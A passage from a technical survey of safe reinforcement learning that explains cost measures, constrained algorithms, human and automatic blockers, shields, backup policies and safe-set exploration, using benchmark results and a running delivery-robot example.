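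*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite after the software it depended on stopped receiving updates. It added new robots, speed limits, tasks with camera input and tasks for several agents, and compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments. Most later experiments in this area use this version.

### Measures that reveal unsafe training

An evaluation of the playground robot's final policy would report 20 close passes a day. The *cumulative cost* of its training was 870, and its cost rate was 54 a day. Both figures show harm during training that the evaluation would miss. Cost rate makes it easier to compare runs of different lengths, but in a long run, later days can bring down the average and hide early harm. If the developer froze the robot's policy on day 16 and kept counting, the average would fall to the limit after another 94 days, although the harm done during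 the ten days in the playground would be unchanged. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also note that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

Low costs can cancel out high ones within an episode too. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, prevent this by setting a threshold τ (tau) for each step and adding up only the excess:

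total violation = sum over all steps of max(0, c(s) − τ)

Suppose cost is speed on a scale from 0 to 1 and the threshold τ is 0.5. A robot that drives one step at 0.9 and four steps at 0.1 has an average cost of 0.26, which is below the threshold. Its *stepwise violation* is 0.4, and driving slowly on the other steps does not reduce it.

Xiong and colleagues also require the agent to avoid states that look safe but from which every action might lead to an unsafe one, such as driving too fast towards a bend. Their algorithm plans backwards from the unsafe states it has found so far. With S states and T steps of training, its total violation grows roughly in proportion to √(ST), and they prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in general. The total therefore keeps growing during training, but at a falling rate. If every unsafe state is clearly over the threshold, the agent can identify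 them sooner, and the total stays below a fixed bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The total can't be zero, because the agent starts without knowing which states are unsafe. These results apply to problems with a finite number of states, where the agent can keep a separate record for each.

#### The longest run of costly steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that one long stay in a forbidden area is worse than several brief crossings of its edge, even if the number of costly steps is the same. The agent also learns more about where the edge is from the brief crossings. They measure long stays with the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each batch of experience, they find the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each episode, divide it by the episode's length, and keep the highest value. For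 each third of training, they then average the highest tenth of these values.

They compared five algorithms on several tasks. In SafetyPointCircle1, a task from Safety-Gymnasium, a simple robot earns reward by moving along a circle but incurs a cost when it leaves a safe zone that covers only part of the circle. The cost limit was 25 per episode. The table shows averages over three training runs of 10 million steps each. SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a self-adjusting penalty to the algorithms SAC and TRPO.

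| | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate in training | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Final cost per episode | 13.2 | 182.4 | 74.7 |
| Final reward | 35.5 | 57.5 | 19.8 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

SAC-Lagrangian earned the most reward, but its final cost was seven times the limit. Of the five algorithms, only CPO had a final policy that met the limit, and it also had by far the lowest cost rate. Yet CPO's EMCC was higher than SAC-Lagrangian's for the last two thirds of training. This difference may come from how Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC. Each CPO batch contained 20 episodes and each SAC-Lagrangian batch only one, and the worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode.

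A comparison from one of their simpler tasks is more convincing. CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO's was lower even though the calculation put it at a disadvantage, because it had ten episodes per batch and WCSAC had one. EMCC can therefore show a difference that cost rate does not. It is less useful for catastrophes, since a fatal collision may last a single step.

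A low cost rate during training also doesn't guarantee a safe final policy. In another task, where the robot must reach a series of goals, CPO had the lowest cost rate of the five, at 0.01, but its final policy averaged a cost of 42.6, well over the limit, and earned a slightly negative reward. The worst half of its test episodes averaged 85.2, exactly twice the overall figure, so the other half must have had no cost. Each training run had only ten test episodes, so the final figures are rough.

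### Reducing violations while the agent learns

One way to reduce harm during training is to begin with a stricter limit than necessary. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start with a small cost budget and gradually raise it to the real one, slowing or reversing the increase if costs overshoot. They had noticed that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of cost, perhaps because the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. They also include the remaining budget in the agent's state, because two robots at the same spot may need to act differently if one has already used up its budget by cutting through a hazard. Their experiments suggest that the gradual schedule can make training safer, though they consider it nearly impossible for a model-free agent to avoid all violations.

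An agent that learns a model of its environment can try out plans in the model before it acts. But if the model is wrong, a plan that looks safe may not be. *Conservative and adaptive penalty* (CAP), a method from Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deals with this by raising the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain:

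predicted cost + κ · u(s, a)

In a small world, the uncertainty u can be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. Four times as many tries halve the surcharge. The surcharge discourages actions the agent has rarely tried, whereas R-max's optimism encourages them. The weight κ (kappa) works like λ in the Lagrangian method, rising when the real cost exceeds the limit and falling when it doesn't.

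In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP came close to the best possible reward with no violations during training. Ma and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large penalty makes violations unlikely throughout training in such worlds, but that penalty may be so large that no policy meets the limit, so they adjust κ instead.

Their harder tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, and a racing car that is controlled from an overhead view of the track and should never skid. In these tests, the model is a set of neural networks, and u reflects how uncertain the networks are. FOCOPS is a model-free method that solves nearly the same problem as CPO.

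| Task and method | Training episodes | Episodes with a violation | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 1,456 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 1,437 |
| HalfCheetah, FOCOPS | 1,000 | 202.8 | 1,591 |
| Car racing, CAP | 200 | 93.3 | 21.7 |
| Car racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 101.3 | −3.2 |
| Car racing, FOCOPS | 1,000 | 581 | 23.4 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP reached a similar reward to PPO-Lagrangian with a tenth of the experience and far fewer violations. The two model-free methods had no violations in their first 100 episodes, but only because they hadn't yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. This task is unusual in that an untrained agent starts out safe.

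An untrained driver skids straight away, and CAP broke the limit in 93 of its 200 racing episodes. PPO-Lagrangian's total was nearly as low, but all of its violations came in the first 200 episodes, and by the end it earned less reward than a car that acts at random. It had apparently stopped skidding because it had stopped driving. CAP is the best of the three methods for safety during training, but skidding that often would still be unacceptable on a real road.

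### Setting the limit to zero

A limit of 25 makes sense for wear on a motor, but Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that it makes much less sense for collisions with pedestrians. They say no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in such cases, so the agent should aim for a cost of exactly zero.

Existing methods handle this badly. With d = 0, the excess over the limit can never be negative, so the Lagrangian weight can rise but never fall, and the agent may become permanently overcautious. CPO tends to get stuck in its recovery step, where it ignores reward. Suppose the delivery robot must cross a road to reach its customers and still sometimes crosses without looking. Staying on its own side is the quickest way to reduce cost, so CPO makes crossing less likely, and the robot may never learn to cross safely.

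SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues published in December 2025, calculates at each update the largest reduction in cost that a small change of policy could achieve. It requires only a fraction of that reduction (75 percent in their main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. The robot can then keep crossing while it learns to look. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version eventually reaches zero cost, and the best reward possible at zero cost, if the problem has finitely many states and a zero-cost policy exists.

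Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten other algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of 20 million steps on each. By the end of training, between 66 and 100 percent of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations, depending on the task. The lowest figure came from a task in which a car drives to a series of goals among many hazards. On that task, 82 percent of CPO's episodes were free of violations, but its reward was negative. CUP earned almost three times as much reward as SB-TRPO, but only 15 percent of its episodes were free of violations. SB-TRPO therefore offers a better compromise than most of the alternatives, but it still broke a supposedly absolute rule in a third of its episodes on this task. Wagner and colleagues recommend using it with other safeguards.

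They also gave the older algorithms a limit of 15 instead of 0. On the easier tasks, the agents used much of the extra allowance without earning much more reward. This supports their view that a positive limit can permit harm for little benefit.

SB-TRPO doesn't address harm during training. Wagner and colleagues assume that all training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, and explicitly leave safe exploration out of their study.

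### Can designers write down the costs?

Every method in this section requires designers to specify in advance what counts as harm. Critics of constrained RL object that this only moves the problem from the reward function to the cost function, where designers can make the same mistakes. For example, if they forget to include a penalty for blocking wheelchair ramps, a robot can park on one all day at zero cost under that function.

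Ray and colleagues reply that an agent could learn its cost function from human judgements, as some agents already learn their rewards. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for another, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is a good reason to keep costs separate from rewards, since developers can reuse and improve a list of known harms. Neither the list nor human judgements will cover a harm that nobody has seen or imagined.

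### Averages and rare catastrophes

Whether a limit on expected cost suits catastrophes depends partly on how the designers assign costs. If a fatal accident has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the episode ends with the accident, then the expected undiscounted cost is the probability of a fatal accident. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per trip would then be a meaningful safety standard. Designers can also limit the probability that total cost exceeds some amount, or the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes.

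The harder problem is that these algorithms estimate cost from recent experience. In the Safety Gym experiments, each update for the simpler robots used a batch of 30 episodes. If a robot's true risk of a fatal accident is 1 in 10,000 per episode, ten times the limit, about 99.7 percent of its batches will contain no accident. For those batches, the estimated cost will be zero, and a Lagrangian method will reduce the penalty. When an accident does happen, the estimate for that batch will jump to 1 in 30, more than 3,000 times the limit. The algorithm would start to correct the policy only after somebody had died, and would probably overcorrect.

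Designers can get around this by assigning costs to more frequent warning signs, such as close passes or excessive speed. The algorithm can then learn from these before anyone is hurt, and limits on expected cost work reasonably well for them. But the limit then applies to close passes rather than deaths, so somebody still has to work out how many close passes lead to one death, and that ratio may change as the robot learns to drive differently.

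## Blocking dangerous actions before they take effect

A *blocker* is a person or program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces dangerous ones with safe ones before they take effect, whereas a cost limit changes the policy only after harm has appeared in the agent's experience. With a blocker, the agent can lack knowledge of the dangers, act at random or forget what it has learned without hurting anyone, as long as the blocker recognises every dangerous action in time and has a safe alternative. The blocker must therefore know what is dangerous, and the methods differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from.

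### Rules written in advance

Designers can write this knowledge down as a fixed rule, like the override that makes a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. The delivery robot might have a rule to brake when something is too near. If it drives at 2 metres per second, takes a tenth of a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1.2 metres to stop, so the rule could make it brake when something is that close.

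This works for a lamp post, but a cyclist coming the other way at 5 metres per second covers 5.5 metres while the robot is stopping, so the robot would have to start braking at 6.7 metres. If it braked for everything within that distance, it could hardly move on a busy pavement. The designers would need separate rules for cyclists, dogs and children chasing balls, each written in terms of what the sensors measure. A rule can also do harm in a situation nobody foresaw, for example by making the helicopter climb into a power line.

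Hard-coded overrides need no training, work from the first step, and can be read by people. The automatic braking that Uber had switched off in its test car was one such override. But Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-written rules don't scale up to complex settings with many kinds of accident. Their own method relies on people, who can often recognise a danger on sight even if they couldn't define it.

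### A person watches, then a program takes over

The method has three stages:

1. A new agent starts to play while a person watches every frame, with the game slowed down so that the person can react. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. The system records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
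2. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and train a neural network on these records to predict which actions the person would block.
3. This classifier takes over from the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The classifier never stops blocking dangerous actions, which matters because the agent can forget to avoid them. The Pong agent kept attempting the forbidden action for as long as it kept learning, and permanent blocking makes such attempts harmless.

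Saunders and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without an overseer | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | more than 10,000 | none |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | more than 10,000 | none |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | more than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

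The protected agents also seemed to improve faster than agents that were penalized for catastrophes but had no blocker, and they reached much better scores.

In Road Runner, the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames, compared with once every 200 without an overseer. The classifier made errors in situations unlike those in its training data. An earlier version had allowed a death about once every 500 frames, partly because people had mislabeled some of its 20,000 training frames. The rate fell to once every 10,000 after the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier.

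A person could avert all three catastrophes at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. Many other accidents can't be averted so late. A player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier, and a driver who enters a bend too fast can't correct this halfway round. To prevent such accidents, an overseer has to understand the task well enough to foresee them.

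#### Setting the threshold

The classifier gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold lets few catastrophes through but also blocks many harmless actions. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn.

False alarms are hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the delivery robot's proposed actions is dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly stops one in 1,000 of the safe ones. At ten actions a second, it would stop about 36 safe actions an hour and one dangerous action about every three hours. Raising the threshold for stopping an action would reduce false alarms, but any dangerous action the classifier let through could cause a collision.

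#### One guard for many agents

A classifier trained on one agent can also block dangerous actions by another. The Pong classifier blocked every catastrophe by agents with different networks and by a version of DQN. It even worked on an agent that had previously earned reward for causing the catastrophe. A developer who tries many algorithms on the same task may therefore need the human overseer only once.

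### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

The classifier needs examples of catastrophic actions, and the person has to watch until the agent has attempted enough of them. Saunders and colleagues calculate the person's time C as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per label, ρ (rho) is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough:

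0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s, or about 4.4 hours

These catastrophes were frequent because the agent was a beginner. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, perhaps because it had already trained on a similar game, the calculation would have been

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days

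without a break, which is about 330 working days of eight hours. The classifier would have been no better for it, since almost all the extra labels would have marked harmless actions.

The safer an agent already is, the more human time it takes to train a guard for it, because it provides fewer examples of danger. A developer would want to put the most careful agent available on the street, but even that agent might need a guard, since it may be careful only in situations like those it has already seen.

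If a careful delivery robot proposes one dangerous action in 100,000, it does so about once every 2.8 hours, and a person watching in real time would need 14 days of continuous driving to collect 120 examples. That many were enough in Pong because the danger was a fixed strip of the screen. If recognising danger in traffic took 12,000 examples, the person would have to watch for almost four years.

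Dangers that the agent reaches only late in training cause a similar problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player can walk off ledges in many rooms, and an agent might take 100 million frames to find them all. At 0.8 seconds per frame, watching those frames would take about two and a half years.

The overseer's speed is a further limit. The researchers could slow Pong down to suit the overseer, but a delivery robot has to keep up with events on the street. In the 0.8 seconds a person took to judge one Pong frame, the robot takes eight actions and travels 1.6 metres.

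Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the time a person spends overseeing the agent. The agent could seek out catastrophes early on, while the person is there to block them, or do so in a simulator. Since a classifier can guard agents it wasn't trained on, a developer might collect examples from a reckless agent and use them to protect a careful one. Running the reckless agent outside a simulator would be risky, because the person would have to catch every dangerous action.

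Another idea is to call the person only when the agent approaches a danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. A program would then have to decide when to call, without ever missing a new kind of danger. This brings back part of the original problem, although noticing that a situation is unfamiliar may be easier than judging whether it is dangerous.

### Shields derived from a specification

If designers can state exactly what must never happen and roughly how the environment behaves, a computer can work out the blocking rules before training begins. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call such a blocker a *shield*. One of their examples is a hot-water tank in which the agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The designers know the following:

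- The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry.
- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second.
- Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed.
- After each change, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

They write the safety rules in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) rules out an overflow. The rule for closing the valve is

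G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

The computer then treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. In each round, the environment picks any behaviour the description allows, such as an inflow of 2 litres and no outflow, and the controller picks an action. The computer finds every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. During training, the shield permits an action only if every possible result is one of these states.

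For the tank, this means the agent may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, or from 94 to the forbidden 100. The shield therefore blocks an action that is harmless at the moment but could cause an overflow seconds later. A rule that reacts only when the tank is nearly full could be too late, because the valve might have to stay open by then.

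Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification from the first step of training, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the description. Both results depend on the description being correct. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres might bring the tank to 102.

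In another test, a simulated car learned to drive round a block with a DQN. The shield took two seconds to compute and required information about which walls were within 60 pixels, or 20 steps of driving. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface, without affecting the score. It read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the emulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A real robot can't read the exact state of its surroundings this way. The rules also didn't cover collisions with other objects, so the shield did nothing to prevent them.

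The approach suits equipment with a few known variables, such as tanks and valves. For the delivery robot, somebody would have to describe everything pedestrians might do. If the description allowed them to step in front of the robot at any moment, the shield might never let the robot leave the depot. If the description excluded such behavior, the guarantee would not cover the cases that matter most. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main disadvantage is needing an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, but argue that this is unavoidable.

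### Comparing an action with a backup plan

A blocker doesn't need a full description of the environment if it has a *backup policy*, a fixed way of behaving that is safe but need not be useful. For the delivery robot, this could be braking to a stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses such a policy in a method called SAILR.

Let Q(s, a) be the estimated risk of harm if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy controls everything afterwards, and let Q(s, μ) be the risk if the backup policy μ (mu) takes over at once. SAILR blocks the action if

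Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where η is a small tolerance. When it blocks an action, the backup policy takes control.

Suppose the robot is near a kerb, where driving on has a 3 percent risk and braking has a 1 percent risk. With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, SAILR makes it brake. If the robot is sliding on ice instead, braking might have a 40 percent risk and steering away a 35 percent risk. SAILR then lets it steer, because steering is safer than braking, the backup action. A blocker that stopped every action with a risk above 5 percent would forbid steering and apply the brakes, even though braking is riskier.

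Wagener and colleagues prove that the probability of harm with the blocker active is at most

estimated risk of the backup from the start + (η + σ) / (1 − γ)

where σ (sigma) allows for errors in the risk estimates. (These probabilities give less weight to harm further in the future.) The division by 1 − γ reflects the fact that the agent may use up the tolerance at every step. With γ = 0.99 and exact estimates, a tolerance of 0.0001 adds at most 1 percent to the risk, but a tolerance of 0.01 adds up to 100 percent and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

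To meet these conditions, the designers must know which states are unsafe, have a backup that is safe from the starting state, and be able to estimate its risk. They don't need to know the reward or exactly how the environment works.

#### Learning to do without the blocker

The shield and the Atari classifier have to stay on after training, because the agent's own policy may still include dangerous actions. SAILR is meant to make the blocker unnecessary by then. For the purposes of learning, the episode ends with a reward of −1 whenever the blocker intervenes, so the agent learns to avoid triggering it. This can reduce the agent's performance, because the best policy might pass through situations that the blocker forbids.

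The tests used a simple moving point, whose backup was to slow to a halt, and a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a height range. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO and a Lagrangian method, and orders of magnitude fewer on the running robot.

One version of SAILR used a crude rule that predicted the height only for the next step. The running robot had no violations while it was learning, but it was consistently unsafe after training when the researchers removed the blocker. They think the rule had blocked every action in some states, so the agent couldn't learn which actions were safe. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the blocker.

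#### When the backup fails

A backup that is safe from the starting state may not work in the situations a learning agent gets into. *SafeExplorer*, a July 2026 study of recovery policies, measured how often the backup succeeded from states that trained agents had actually reached. The success rate was at least 97 percent for two simulated robots but only 70 to 91 percent for a third, the four-legged Ant. On the Ant, two methods that rely on such a backup did no better than ordinary PPO, and the robot fell between 38,000 and 55,000 times under each of the three methods. The agents kept returning to unsafe states, the backup kept failing, and they never learned to avoid those states by themselves.

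### Planning a few steps ahead

Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, use a planner in place of a fixed backup policy. *Model predictive control* is a standard engineering technique that plans a short sequence of actions with a model of the system, carries out only the first one, and then plans again. Their *safety guide* does the following at every step:

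1. It takes the probabilities that the agent's policy gives to different actions.
2. It plans the next 15 steps so that the probability of being outside the safe region is below 1 percent at each of them.
3. It also requires the plan to end in a region from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise a plan could end at full speed just in front of a wall.
4. Among the plans that meet these conditions, it picks the one whose first move is closest to what the policy proposed.

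If the policy proposes a safe action, the guide leaves it unchanged. If not, the guide corrects the action, and the agent receives a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that it learns to propose safe actions itself.

In the main experiment, a simulated quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) earned reward for hovering near the ground. An episode ended in failure if it hit the ground or tilted by more than 0.5 radians. The guide prevented any such failure for a million training steps, or about 5.6 hours of simulated flight. Afterwards, the policy flew full-length episodes without the guide.

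The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this. With a tolerance of 1 percent per step, it allows an average of 10,000 unsafe states in a million steps. The quadrotor probably did better because Pfrommer and colleagues added a safety margin. The guide treated any tilt beyond 0.45 radians as unsafe, so it could still correct a small overshoot.

The guide also had a perfect model. It requires known linear dynamics,

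sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ

where the matrices A and B determine how the present state and action produce the next state. The simulator used the same equations, so nothing could happen that the guide couldn't predict. A real quadrotor follows such equations only approximately, and only while it is nearly level. The reported results also come from the best five of ten training runs. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn without a single violation if its designers already know how the system moves and where it is safe, but few problems outside a simulator are that well understood.

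### People and blockers on real robots

Human takeovers have become a common part of training robot arms. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, an established method in which an operator watches and takes control whenever the robot needs help, people controlled 54 percent of all training steps, and 77 percent on towel folding. The trained policies succeeded in 84 percent of test attempts.

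Their own method uses two programs for most of this work. One steers the arm back towards a recorded successful movement, and the other carries out scripted actions such as reopening the gripper. A third program learns when to use each one and when to let the arm follow its own policy. Human control fell to 0.77 percent of steps and success rose to 90 percent, after 29 to 131 minutes of training per task. A person still had to be there to take over in an emergency.

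These figures count human-controlled steps, so they don't show how many dangerous actions were prevented. Most of the human takeovers that the programs replaced were routine corrections that helped the robot learn. In two of the tasks, a robot trained for the same time without any help had a final success rate of zero. With the new method, the remaining human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the policy might still steer the arm into unsafe states.

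*Q-OIL* (2026) also suggests that people often step in for reasons other than danger. Eight participants supervised simulated robots and intervened when they saw fit, which tended to be when the robot had stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. A classifier trained on interventions like these might learn to recognise stuck robots instead of dangerous ones. The Atari overseers avoided this problem by agreeing beforehand on what counted as a catastrophe.

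Blockers that learn from examples have reduced accidents on real robot arms, but people have to provide the examples. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict failures a few steps ahead and a recovery policy to avoid them. Before the robot started learning by itself, people spent 30 to 60 minutes per task deliberately steering it into failures and recording recoveries and successful attempts. Across three tasks with 50 training episodes each, failures that would have required a person's help fell by 73 percent. Collecting dangerous examples this way is practical when the failure is a ball rolling out of bounds or a pushed object hitting a wall, but examples of a delivery robot hitting pedestrians could only be collected with dummies.

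In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) deal with unfamiliar situations by having the blocker step in when its prediction is uncertain, as well as when it predicts danger. They trained a real robot arm to plug a USB connector into a computer's circuit board without pressing too hard or touching forbidden areas. The table gives averages over three training sessions of three hours each.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
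|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations, no blocker | 37 | 70% |
| Older blocker that responds only to predicted risk | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

SEVI had the fewest unsafe events and the best final policy, so the blocker didn't prevent the robot from learning. A version that didn't account for uncertainty in its predictions had 32 unsafe events, which suggests that most of the improvement over the older blocker came from intervening when predictions were uncertain. But SEVI still had 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes. In separate tests of failure prediction, it recognised 82 percent of unsafe attempts under familiar conditions, but 57 percent with extra objects in view or the cables in a different position.

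## Exploring only from known safe ground

Blockers that learn from examples are least reliable in situations unlike their training examples. Another approach keeps the agent out of such situations until it can handle them. The agent starts from a region, a policy or a teacher already known to be safe, and explores further only where recovery is assured.

Suppose a drone is falling at 6 metres per second, and its motors can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs

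v² / 2a = 6² / (2 × 4) = 4.5 metres

At a height of 4.5 metres, the drone must therefore brake at once. To explore, it needs extra height, and how much depends on what the experiment might do. Suppose the drone tries an unfamiliar command for half a second, and the worst that could happen is that its motors cut out. It would then fall another 4.2 metres and reach 10.9 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 14.9 metres, so the drone should try the command only above about 19 metres. The *safe set* is every combination of height and speed from which the drone can still recover.

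This depends on knowing how hard the drone can brake. If its true deceleration is 3 metres per second squared instead of 4, a drone that starts braking 4.5 metres above the ground hits it at 3 metres per second.

### Being able to get back

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. Their agent has a home state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways its world might work. Somebody may recall the agent at a random moment T. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* (delta-safe) if there is a return policy such that

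P(the agent gets home after a recall at time T) ≥ δ

For a helicopter, this means that it can land safely with probability δ whenever the experimenters decide to end the flight.

A list of forbidden states is too simple a definition of safety, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits a state. A robot might cross a soft lawn once without trouble but sink in if it crosses all day. Requiring only that a way back exists is also too simple, because the agent might not know which way it is.

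Planning with an average of the possible worlds can be even worse. Suppose the delivery robot can roll down a grassy bank, and there is a 50 percent chance that the bank is too steep to climb back up. In the averaged world, each attempt to climb succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home. In the real world, either the first attempt works or none ever will, so the robot has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck.

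Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They instead use a cautious estimate, which can be quick to compute but rules out some safe exploration. In one small grid, a move had a 20 percent chance of leaving the agent stranded, but their estimate was 40 percent.

They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in craters. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

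| Required probability of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the averaged world did just as badly, even when its safety requirement was set at a probability of 0.98. Some caution therefore helps an agent learn on ground full of traps, although among the cautious rovers, those with less strict requirements learned more.

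An agent can cause harm and still get home, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires each step to be safe and the agent to have a safe way back. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a smoothly varying quantity from nearby measurements and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. On a smaller patch of the same Martian terrain, the method explored over 80 percent of the ground the rover could safely reach. A version that didn't require a way back soon reached a place with no safe route onward.

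### Widening the safe set

On a map, the safe set is a patch of ground. For an agent with a complicated body or a camera, it is more useful to think of a set of safe policies. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, describe an algorithm, ActSafe, that enlarges such a set as it learns:

1. It starts with at least one policy whose expected cost is known to be within the limit d.
2. From the data so far, it learns a model that predicts what each action will do and how uncertain each prediction is.
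3. It counts a policy as safe only if the expected cost stays within d in every world that fits the data, including the worst.
4. Among the safe policies, it runs the one that leads to the situations the model is least sure about.
5. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies pass the test in step 3.
6. After a set number of episodes, it stops looking for uncertainty and maximises reward.

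Step 4 is optimistic, much as R-max is, but only within the set of safe policies. An agent that pursued reward alone might never collect the data showing that a better route is safe.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe runs stays within the cost limit, and that it ends up close to the best policy it can reach through safe steps. The proof assumes that the world responds smoothly to small changes in state and action, that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and that the designers know a limit on how complicated the world's behaviour can be. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption about braking on a wet path, but less so at a kerb, where a centimetre can separate a safe position from a fall.

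In two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties over ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the model's best estimate without allowing for uncertainty did incur them. ActSafe's caution somewhat lowered its final reward.

The larger tests used camera images in Safety Gym, with neural networks as the model. As and colleagues considered it impractical to guarantee safety with an untrained network and no other knowledge, so they gave every algorithm 200,000 steps of experience before requiring it to be safe. After that, ActSafe broke the limit much less than the other algorithms, including CPO. The unprotected period was less than 5 percent of the data, but at ten steps a second, the delivery robot would drive for about five and a half hours in that time. As and colleagues intend this stage to be supervised, so something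 other than ActSafe has to provide the safety at first.

### Zero violations and the price in reward

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, work out how much reward an agent loses by staying within its limit from the start. They assume that it already knows a *strictly safe* policy, whose expected cost c₀ is below the limit τ. They measure the loss by *regret*:

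Regret(K) = sum over K episodes of (V* − Vₖ)

Here V* is the expected reward of the best policy within the limit, and Vₖ is the expected reward of the policy the agent used in episode k. If the best permitted policy delivers 20 parcels a day, and the robot's policies deliver 12 on the first day and 15 on the second, its regret after two days is 8 + 5 = 13.

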